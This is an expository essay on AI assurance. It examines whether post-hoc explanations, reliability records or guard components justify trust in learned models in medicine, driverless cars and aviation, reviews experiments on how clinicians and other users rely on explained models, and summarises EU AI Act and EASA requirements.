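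An explanation that persuades people but fails the first two premises produces trust without grounds. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that Babic and colleagues think explaining an opaque medical model after the fact is likely to give people a false impression that they understand it better, which they call "ersatz understanding". Such an explanation has the same effect as the attractive interface, and it could do more damage because a doctor who believes she has checked the model's reasons may stop looking for other signs of error.

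### Trust from a record of reliability

The best-known examples of trust without explanation come from medicine, where doctors trust some drugs because of their results in patients. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have given lithium to stabilise patients' moods for about half a century, and why it works is still uncertain.

Plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to prevent it. The researchers stopped the trial early because these people were developing cancer and dying at a higher rate than the comparison group.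 Most new drugs have a theory behind them, but only about one in ten that enter development gains approval.

On this view, a hospital should use a model only for tasks at which it has proved accurate. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia models, for instance, was dangerous only in a use for which nobody had tested them. A hospital that chose a readable model with a higher error rate would accept more mistakes in exchange for an explanation that might not prevent any.

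Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give this view a philosophical basis. They begin with an objection to post-hoc explanation, in which a program P produces a heat map or a decision tree to explain an opaque model A. They argue that P is also too complicated for anyone to follow step by step, so people have no better reason to believe P's account of A than to believe A's own output.

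Their alternative is computational reliabilism, which holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them. Write T for the event that the system's next results are trustworthy, R for the case in which the process is reliable, and L for the case in which it is unreliable and its earlier results were right by luck. The definition then requires

P(T | R) > P(T | L)

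In their example, medical staff are justified in trusting a program's chemotherapy doses because the program is reliable. The evidence for its reliability comes from comparisons of its results with known solutions and experimental data, checks that the results are not artefacts of how the developers built the model, its history of successes and failures, and expert judgement.

The formula is too weak for a safety case. A program that gives the right dose 70 per cent of the time satisfies it if a lucky but unreliable program would be right 50 per cent of the time, and no hospital should use either. Computational reliabilism describes what kind of evidence counts, but a safety case also needs a target error rate.

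The objection to P is also weaker if one accepts the rest of the theory. If a good record can justify trust in an opaque model, it can justify trust in an opaque explainer too. A trial with planted faults would supply such a record without anyone understanding how the explainer works. Durán and Jongsma also leave room for explanation. They say that computational reliabilism does not require transparency, by which they mean making a model's inner workings interpretable, but they later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. They do not explain how the two claims fit together. In *Response to our reviewers*, they say that one of their critics' most common worries concerns the merits of computational reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

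They also separate trusting a result from acting on it. Suppose a reliable algorithm finds that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others, also for safety, would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups can fully trust the prediction, so explaining how the algorithm reached it would not settle their disagreement about which risk to take. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, focusing on this gap between justified belief and justified action.

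*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) makes a more practical objection to relying on explanations. Ghassemi and colleagues think that, in decisions about individual patients, current methods are unlikely to create trust among health workers, reveal how a model reaches its decisions or reduce bias, as people hope they will. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports a talk by Ghassemi, says that explanations can and should help people audit and monitor systems to catch their flaws and biases. This fits the difference between the operator and the assessor. A doctor with one patient and one heat map has no way to check the map, while an auditor can compare thousands of maps, form a suspicion and test it. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) is,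 as its title suggests, more favourable to explanations, but it too describes a continuing debate about whether the methods are reliable.

### Confidence in the surrounding system

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) accept neither testing nor explanation as sufficient grounds for trusting a learned component. They hold that when a system needs very high confidence, engineers must not only test its critical components but also thoroughly understand how they work. They consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning. If both claims are right, engineers should avoid building systems whose safety depends on a learned component working correctly.

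Bloomfield and Rushby instead propose placing confidence in other parts of the system. Their *Models Are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) describes two ways to do this. A guard is a separate component that checks or limits what the learned component can do, and defence in depth uses several layers of protection so that one failure does not cause harm. A guard on the chemotherapy program could block any dose above a fixed maximum for the patient's weight. It would need only a few lines of conventional code, which engineers could read and test completely. The hospital would then not have to rely on the network to avoid a massive overdose.

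In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby contrast "safe use of AI" with "safe AI" and argue that assurance should aim at safe use. An explanation then no longer has to show that the network is correct, which is very hard, but it can still help engineers discover what kinds of mistake the guard must catch.

A guard protects only against failures that a simpler component can recognise. The dose limit does not protect a patient who receives half the dose she needs, because that dose is within the limit. In a car, a guard that stops for every solid object ahead would also stop for a cardboard box, and one that can tell a box from a child may need a neural network. *Models Are Central to AI Assurance* treats perception as the central difficulty. The car uses learned perception to build its model of the world, and engineers cannot assure the accuracy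 of that model. The safety case for such systems still needs evidence about the network.

### When the record no longer applies

A record of reliability is evidence about the conditions in which it was collected. According to Jacovi and colleagues, test data can justify trust only if the data represent the real cases correctly, those cases don't change much over time, and the measure of success matches what people trust the model to do. Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, but a system's reliability varies between institutions. Durán and Jongsma concede this, citing IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose reliability differed between a cancer centre in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen.

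Explanation can help when conditions change, because it can show which changes matter. If a hospital buys a new X-ray machine, the tool's record on the old machine doesn't show whether it will work on the new one. If the staff know that the tool depends on a sharp outline of the diaphragm, they can check whether the outline is still sharp in a few images from the new machine. Similarly, doctors who know that the liver breaks down a drug can reduce the dose for a patient with liver disease, even if the trials excluded such patients.

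Defenders of reliability can reply that the hospital should test the tool again. Retesting works well where failures are fairly common and easy to recognise. By the 3/p rule, 300 patients without an error are enough to show an error rate below one in 100, and a busy hospital can collect that many cases quickly. But before approving a system, no hospital or carmaker can count failures that occur once in a million cases. Drug trials of a few thousand patients can miss rare side effects for the same reason.

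The answer therefore depends on the setting. For a diagnostic tool with frequent and checkable results, local testing is better evidence than any current explanation. For a driverless car, feasible testing falls far short of providing the required confidence, so an explanation could contribute more. But the first two premises would have to hold to a very high standard, which the methods available for large networks do not meet. Bloomfield and Rushby's guards are more dependable than explanations wherever engineers can build them.

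Another argument for explanation concerns the people who use a model. Suppose an opaque model is right for 92 patients in 100 and doctors always follow it. A readable model is right for 90, but because doctors can follow its reasoning, they notice and fix four of its ten errors and never overrule a correct answer. The readable model then leads to 94 correct decisions and the opaque one to 92. This result depends on how the doctors are assumed to behave. If they noticed only one error in ten, or overruled a few correct answers, the opaque model would be the better choice.

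### Stating what the decision-maker understands

All three premises concern an explanation of the model, but the person who approves a system also has to understand its safety case. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) think that shorter deadlines and AI-written documents have made this inference less certain. They give a detailed method for Bloomfield's proposal that this understanding should itself be assessable. Their paper is about the most capable general-purpose AI models, but they consider the problem relevant to any safety-critical system.

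The decision-maker has to understand the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why this is the right decision to be making. Barrett and colleagues treat the last as a condition for the others, because someone can understand a safety case perfectly and still be answering the wrong question. For example, an official might carefully decide whether a driverless taxi is safe enough for the whole city without considering whether to allow it only in certain districts.

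The first document in their method is the understanding basis. It starts from a safety case and adds arguments that the understanding it contains is good enough for the decision. These arguments cover four points:

- **Internal coherence.** The argument is logically sound and survives a search for defeaters.
- **Tethering.** Evidence supports the argument, and people can trust where that evidence came from.
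- **Felicitous falsehoods.** The simplifications are close enough to the truth for this decision. A metro map, for example, distorts distances but makes the connections clear.
- **External coherence.** The case agrees with other knowledge about similar systems, or explains why it does not.

Post-hoc explanations fit naturally under the third point. Anyone who uses a decision tree to summarise a detector in a safety case would have to argue that the pictures on which the two disagree do not matter for this decision. Barrett and colleagues also warn that a case can be too coherent because its writers have left out awkward facts or smoothed over experts' disagreements.

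The second document, the personal understanding statement, is a small assurance case in which the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make the decision. To support the claim, she has to show that, for each of the four objects, she can follow the reasoning, explain it in her own words, predict how the case would change if the system or evidence changed, challenge it, and say how it would need revising. The tests include defending the case without an AI tool and responding to a plausible but logically flawed AI-generated text.

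Nobody can do this for every part of a complex system, so the statement allows "warranted deference". The decision-maker can admit that she could not reconstruct part of the case herself, as long as she knows what role that part plays and can justify trusting the people who produced it. She should also record any unease, which becomes a defeater if investigation does not resolve it.

The statement includes a register of what she does not understand. For each item, she records how well she grasps it and whether the decision depends on her grasping it. Entries for a driverless taxi might look like this:

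| Item | Grasp | Does the decision depend on it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the camera compresses its pictures | Its role only | No, because the tests used the same camera | Record it and go on |
| Whether the detector relies on the stripes of a crossing | None | Yes, because the taxi will also use roads without crossings | Find out, justify deferring to someone who knows, or do not decide |

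The register shows where incomprehensible behaviour matters. Most gaps in anyone's understanding of a neural network are harmless to a particular decision, and the second question requires the decision-maker to identify the ones that are not. Answering it does not fill those gaps, so if nobody knows whether the detector relies on the stripes, she still has no one she can properly defer to.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method in two cases. A team of four, supported by a research leader and the method's inventor, worked on them for 12 weeks. The main case was an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people and whose chief executive wants an AI model to write some of their software. The model's developer had published a safety case, but it covered use inside the developer's own company, and the team found serious defeaters they could not resolve. They redefined the system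 to include more safeguards and replaced the decision to deploy the model with a less critical one, whether to invest in further safeguards and evidence. Writing the personal statements also made team members admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped to build.

For the second case, the team chose the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, because it involves much greater uncertainty and higher stakes. They only sketched how the method would apply, but they could still identify less well-supported parts of the argument. They had to rely more on theory and indirect evidence because there was no specific system to examine.

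The trials show that people can produce these documents and that doing so can change a decision, but not that the method measures understanding or leads to better decisions. The team devised tests for the decision-maker, but nobody took them. The company was fictional, there was little evidence for its new safeguards, and the team did not complete the analysis of remaining risk. No second team worked on the same problem with an ordinary safety case, so some of the improvements may have come from 12 weeks of careful attention.

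In a large organisation, a chief executive may defer to the head of technology, who defers to the head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. Each step may be reasonable, but the person who makes the decision can end up far removed from anyone who understands the system. Barrett and colleagues leave open what criteria would show that such a chain is justified.

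## Experiments on how people rely on explained models

Researchers use rating scales to find out whether people adjust their stated trust when they receive an explanation. They measure reliance by counting how often people act on the model's output, and they need separate counts for when the model is right and when it is wrong.

### Agreement and judgement

Suppose a doctor uses a tool to decide whether each of 100 patients has pneumonia. The tool is right for 80 of them and wrong for 20. With only two possible answers, the doctor is right whenever she rejects a wrong output and wrong whenever she rejects a right one. The table gives invented counts for three versions of the tool:

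| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the tool when it is right (80 patients) | 64 | 70 | 72 |
| Follows the tool when it is wrong (20 patients) | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| Total agreement | 72 | 86 | 76 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 74 | 88 |

The persuasive explanation raises agreement from 72 patients to 86, but the doctor makes two more mistakes. A hospital that measured only agreement would choose the persuasive explanation, although the informative one leads to 14 more correct decisions.

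A test that includes only correct outputs has the same weakness, because the persuasive explanation then looks better than no explanation. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations but acknowledges using only cases in which the advice was correct.

People can also reach the same wrong answer as the model without seeing its output. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 29 of 51 consultations when they could see its suggestion, and in 19 of 47 when the researchers hid it. The difference was not statistically significant. Without the second group, the researchers might have attributed all 29 errors to the AI.

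Stated trust is a poor substitute for these counts. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 118 people without medical expertise rated counterfactuals above two other kinds of explanation for understanding, trust and satisfaction. Such ratings do not show whether anyone made better decisions. Another review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found only five studies that measured clinicians' performance, attitudes and decisions together.

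### Visible weights and unusual apartments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a simple, visible model helps people notice its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two facts about each apartment, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some people could see the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same for almost every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

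The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at predicting its output, which is close to Ward and Habli's test of transparency. They also reported a quarter of a point more confidence in the model, on a five-point scale, than people who had the eight-fact model without its weights. But they followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments, even though most people would have done better if they had copied the model's predictions instead of adjusting them.

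The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw any model, and visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting the mistake. In the fourth, the researchers warned half of the 800 participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved their estimates, and the researchers found no significant difference between warned participants who saw the weights and those who did not. The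 evidence for the warning is stronger because the researchers assigned it at random within one experiment, whereas the third experiment differed from the first two in several ways.

### More acceptance without more accuracy

Many earlier studies had reported that explanations make people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI alone in those studies was usually more accurate than the people, whether or not they had its help. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with an explained model, but the model alone was right 87 per cent of the time. Anything that persuades people to agree with such a model will raise their accuracy, even if it does not improve their judgement.

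Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online and put about 100 in each group. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or phrases, and for the logic questions, it was a short argument written by a person.

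On all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. People judged 89 per cent of beer reviews correctly when shown the AI's confidence, and 88 per cent when also shown an explanation of its answer. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. On book reviews, the explanation improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot, so people learned to rely on it less.

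They also tried an explanation that gave evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, since people who doubt a wrong answer still have to work out the right one.

### Clinicians with accurate and biased models

Doctors know more about their patients than online workers know about New York apartments, so they might make better use of an explanation. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

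Each clinician received two cases without AI to establish a baseline, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps on the chest X-rays. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, and that the maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

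Baseline accuracy was 73.0 per cent. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the maps recovered 2.3 points of accuracy, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2, so the experiment does not show whether the maps helped. Even a gain of 7.2 points would leave the clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without AI.

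These maps contained a clue to the fault, but to use it a clinician had to notice the highlighted bone, realise that it was irrelevant to pneumonia, and then disregard the prediction. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

Even very experienced people can rely on wrong advice from a model, a problem that explanations are supposed to solve. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. These figures do not show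 what effect an explanation would have had.

The review of medical imaging methods rates only eight studies (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5 per cent accurate on their own, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps was not significant.

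### Results across hundreds of experiments

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed the results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. A positive value means that people with AI did better than the group or system they were compared with.

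People with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.64) but did worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. The results depended much more on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

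Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and people with the AI 90 per cent. On fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55, 73 and 69 per cent. The researchers hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the AI. If so, an explanation may be of little help to someone who lacks the skill to judge it.

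The same team later automated the analysis, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover only generative AI, such as language models:

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Results combined | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI compared with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| People with AI compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
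| Link with explanations | Not significant | Larger gains over people alone |

The change in the last row is encouraging but hard to interpret. When the AI performs better than people do alone, people can improve their results by blindly agreeing with it, as in the hotel review studies. Comparing the combined result with whichever of the two performs better alone avoids this problem, but only 171 of the 1,955 results allow that comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues also stress that this part of their analysis is exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. Their human checks of the AI agents' work were small.

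### Explanations written by language models

Fluent prose is easier to read than a heat map, and it may also be more persuasive. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations on 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and scans. One group had no AI. The others had output from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning.

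Radiologists who read the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that this reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

Their other results make this doubtful. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis, so the groups received advice of different quality. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage after one statistical adjustment for this difference, but the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

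When both the diagnosis and the accompanying text were wrong, the radiologists also followed the advice about equally often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4 per cent of cases) and with the plain diagnosis (30.6 per cent). With the list, they followed a wrong first diagnosis in 80 per cent of such cases, although doctors routinely use such lists to keep alternatives in mind.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the effect of such explanations can depend on the task. In their first experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles. Their accuracy was 37.0 per cent alone, 49.8 per cent after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after they then saw an explanation, which was either a heat map or text from a language model. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, although it did not improve their accuracy.

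Two further experiments used an AI that was right for 60 per cent of the questions, with 20 people in each group. The table compares people who saw a language model's explanation with people who saw the AI's estimated probability for each answer:

| | Agreed when the AI was right | Gave the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% |
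| LSAT logic questions, explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| LSAT logic questions, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the puzzles, the differences between kinds of support were not statistically significant. On the logic questions, explanations raised overall accuracy to 72.5 per cent, compared with 48.5 per cent for people who saw only the AI's answer. The AI itself scored 60 per cent, so blindly agreeing with it would not have produced this result. However, the groups were small, and the paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for the correction of errors, which suggests that one was copied by mistake.

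Explanations from language models can also produce the harmful pattern that Bansal and colleagues found. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on the AI more when they saw an explanation, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

### Conditions under which explanations helped

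The success on logic questions probably has to do with how easily people could check the explanation. The question contains everything needed to test a written argument, and a careful reader can find the step that doesn't follow. A heat map on an X-ray gives a doctor much less to check. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes earlier research that is consistent with this. Explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers from a language model, while sources that people could verify reduced reliance on the wrong ones.

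Explanations also improved clinicians' overall performance in a study described in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review. The study varied whether the advice was correct, and the researchers defined performance as accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. The review links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that seemed highly reassuring, so a result from an unhurried experiment may not hold in a busy ward.

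Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes this from attempts to help users understand the system. This approach includes cognitive forcing, which means designing the interface so that users have to weigh the evidence for themselves. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), cited by Vaccaro and colleagues, report that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance. The apartment experiments are consistent with this, since visible weights did no harm when people had made their own estimates first.

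There is less evidence about training users. In the earlier dog-classifier experiment, people rejected the defective model only when they had both a warning about false cues and a concept-based explanation. This suggests that users should be taught which faults to look for, as well as how to read the display.

Doctors may not discover an AI tool's faults just by using it, so a hospital should not assume that they will. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as having high or low sensitivity to a medicine. Both groups responded equally well to treatment, but the physicians struggled to learn this from the results of each treatment.

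### Testing the user as a safeguard

A safety case may list "the user can see the explanation" as a control against the model's errors. This control works only if users correct enough wrong outputs without overruling too many right ones. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that users put right, and r the share of right outputs that they replace with a wrong answer. Then

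final error rate = e · (1 − c) + (1 − e) · r

and the user's check reduces errors only if

e · c > (1 − e) · r

In the logic experiment, the AI got 40 of every 100 questions wrong (e = 0.4). People fixed 19 of those errors (c = 0.475) and added about 6.5 of their own (r = 0.108). On the puzzles, people with the same kind of explanation fixed about 6.5 errors per 100 questions and added 9.5, so they did slightly worse than the AI alone.

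A control that works with a weak model may do harm with a strong one. If people treated a model that was right 95 per cent of the time as they treated the AI in the logic experiment, they would fix 2.4 errors in every 100 cases and add 10.3, which would reduce accuracy from 95 to 87 per cent. People would probably overrule a better model less often, but they might then miss more of its errors. The engineers have to test the model they intend to use and measure how often people fix its errors and how often they add new ones.

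The formula counts all errors equally, but a safety case should weight them by the harm they cause. Doctors who doubt a correct output may sometimes order an unnecessary scan, and that may be acceptable if such doubt also helps them catch a missed cancer.

The claim in the safety case should therefore state a result, such as "doctors who see the explanation correct at least half of the tool's wrong outputs and wrongly overrule fewer than 2 per cent of its right ones". The second limit matters as much as the first for a tool with an error rate of 5 per cent, because doctors who corrected half of its errors would still add more errors than they removed if they wrongly overruled more than 2.6 per cent of its right outputs.

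A test of this claim needs the people who will use the tool, working with their usual time and workload. It also needs a comparison group without the explanation, because doctors might catch the same errors without it, and enough wrong outputs, including the kinds of failure that the safety case relies on doctors to catch. To estimate c to within ten percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, the engineers need about 100 independent decisions on wrong outputs. If the tool is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, they need about 2,000 ordinary cases to get that many. They could save time by adding more errors to the test, but doctors who see the tool fail often may become more careful than they would be at work.

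Giving users a false explanation can test whether they read explanations critically. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* randomly reassigned the scores in the explanations for ten cases, so that they no longer matched the right inputs, and did not tell the clinicians. If users accept a tool's output as readily with a scrambled explanation as with the real one, the explanation is not a working check, and the safety case needs a different control.

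### Engineers and assessors

Almost all of these experiments study operators, and there is little evidence about engineers and assessors. Bansal and colleagues mention research in which explanations misled data scientists into trusting models too much when deciding whether to deploy them, but that research measured trust by ratings.

Explanation did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues design their experiment. They could see that their model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they knew it would give an absurd price for an apartment with too many bathrooms. They used this to create the cases that participants failed to correct, and they write that such cases would have been harder to find with a black box. Seeing the weights helped them look for inputs that would make the model fail, although it distracted participants who had one price to estimate.

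However, these researchers had built the model themselves, and it was a sum of only a few terms. An outside assessor examining a large network under a deadline might do much worse. To test assessors directly, researchers could plant faults in some models, give explanations to only some of the assessors, and count how many sound and defective models each group approved. The dog-classifier experiment was similar, but it collected ratings instead of decisions.

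## What standards and regulators ask of explanations

Regulators tend to ask that certain people understand specific things about a system, such as where it is likely to fail, and let the developer decide how to achieve that. They seldom ask the developer to explain how a neural network works inside.

How far an assessor can insist on an explanation depends on whether the requirement comes from a law, a standard, guidance or draft rules. A law binds a developer from the date it starts to apply. A standard is usually binding only when a law, a contract or the developer's own safety case refers to it. Guidance and draft rules are not binding by themselves, but an authority can make parts of them a condition of approving a particular product.

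### Confidence for the authority and help for the operator

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) gives explanations two purposes in certification: to give the authority confidence in the system, and to help the operator control it. The contributors worked for Airbus, Thales, Renault, the French railway company SNCF and other firms and research bodies.

The first purpose is very demanding, because the group says people understand a system if they can infer how it will behave without running experiments. An authority that understood a pedestrian detector in this sense could tell whether it would find someone on a road without stripes, without testing it there. Delseny and colleagues see no guarantee that anyone can produce such explanations for learned models. They also warn of a lack of concrete methods for showing that an explanation is correct.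 That warning still largely holds, since even a heat map that passes the scrambling test may be wrong.

Helping the operator can require much less knowledge of the network. What people need to know depends on how much the system does by itself:

| Level of autonomy | Who needs the explanation, and when | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The system works without any human intervention | Investigators, after a failure | The root cause, and in what other circumstances the same failure could occur |
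| The system can hand control to an operator | The operator, at the handover | The situation, the reason for the handover, the problem the system could not solve, and the available actions |
| An operator supervises the system and can overrule it | The driver or doctor, in time to overrule it | For a driver, what the car has decided and which objects led to the decision; for a doctor, why the system chose this diagnosis over the others |

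According to the white paper, the operator does not need to understand the model's internal logic at a handover, and trying to explain it could be counterproductive because the operator may have to react quickly. A driver with a few seconds to act needs to know that the car has lost the lane markings, and a heat map would only take up some of that time. Developers can test this kind of explanation in the usual way, by having people use the system and checking whether they take over correctly.

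Investigators have a harder task. Suppose a driverless car fails to detect a wheelchair user at dusk. The cause could be the wheelchair, the light or the two together, and it determines who else is in danger and what a repair has to cover. Delseny and colleagues think an explanation after an accident should be valued above all for whether it establishes which cases the fault affects.

The white paper describes itself as a snapshot of unfinished work. It lists as open challenges whether and how far certification needs explainability, and when an explanation is acceptable. One of its reviewers was Guillaume Soudain of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), who later wrote the agency's guidance on machine learning.

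### What the EU AI Act requires

European law gave people some right to an explanation before the AI Act. When an organisation makes certain automated decisions about a person, the General Data Protection Regulation lets that person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Delseny and colleagues point out that the regulation does not specify how complete this information must be. They expect safety requirements for critical systems to demand more.

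Article 13 of the AI Act (2024) requires the provider of a system classed as high-risk to make it transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret its output and use that output appropriately. The instructions must describe, among other things, the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps to explain its output. This wording seems to allow a system with no such ability, provided that deployers can interpret the output in some other way.

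Under Article 14, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system while it runs, as far as is appropriate, to understand its capacities and limitations, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The article mentions interpretation tools as an example of what can help them interpret the output. The law therefore requires a degree of understanding, with explanation as one possible way to achieve it.

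The evidence goes into the technical documentation, where the provider must assess the measures that help deployers interpret the output. The Act sets no threshold for this assessment, so a provider could describe a heat map without testing whether it helps users catch errors.

Neither article applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, has postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that certain other EU safety laws already cover.

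The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to the rules of their own sectors, but requires future versions of those rules to take its high-risk requirements into account. A car's pedestrian detector will therefore not have to meet Articles 13 and 14 directly.

### Aviation: explanations for engineers and for crew

EASA describes NPA 2025-07, its proposed rules for aviation, as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the part of the AI Act containing Articles 13 and 14. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates the proposal to 10 November 2025 and gives its full title, which also covers acceptable means of compliance and guidance material.

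The proposal is not yet law. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA still had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation.

EASA's reason for including explanations for crew is close to the white paper's second purpose. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency presents explanation during operation as a key way to ensure that operators understand a system's limitations and can safely intervene. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants more, telling Halldale that black-box systems, whose processing nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical uses in aviation. Taken literally, this would exclude any large neural network from such uses. EASA's proposal instead limits the risk by initially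 restricting how critical a function AI may perform and by forbidding safety-related systems to keep learning in service.

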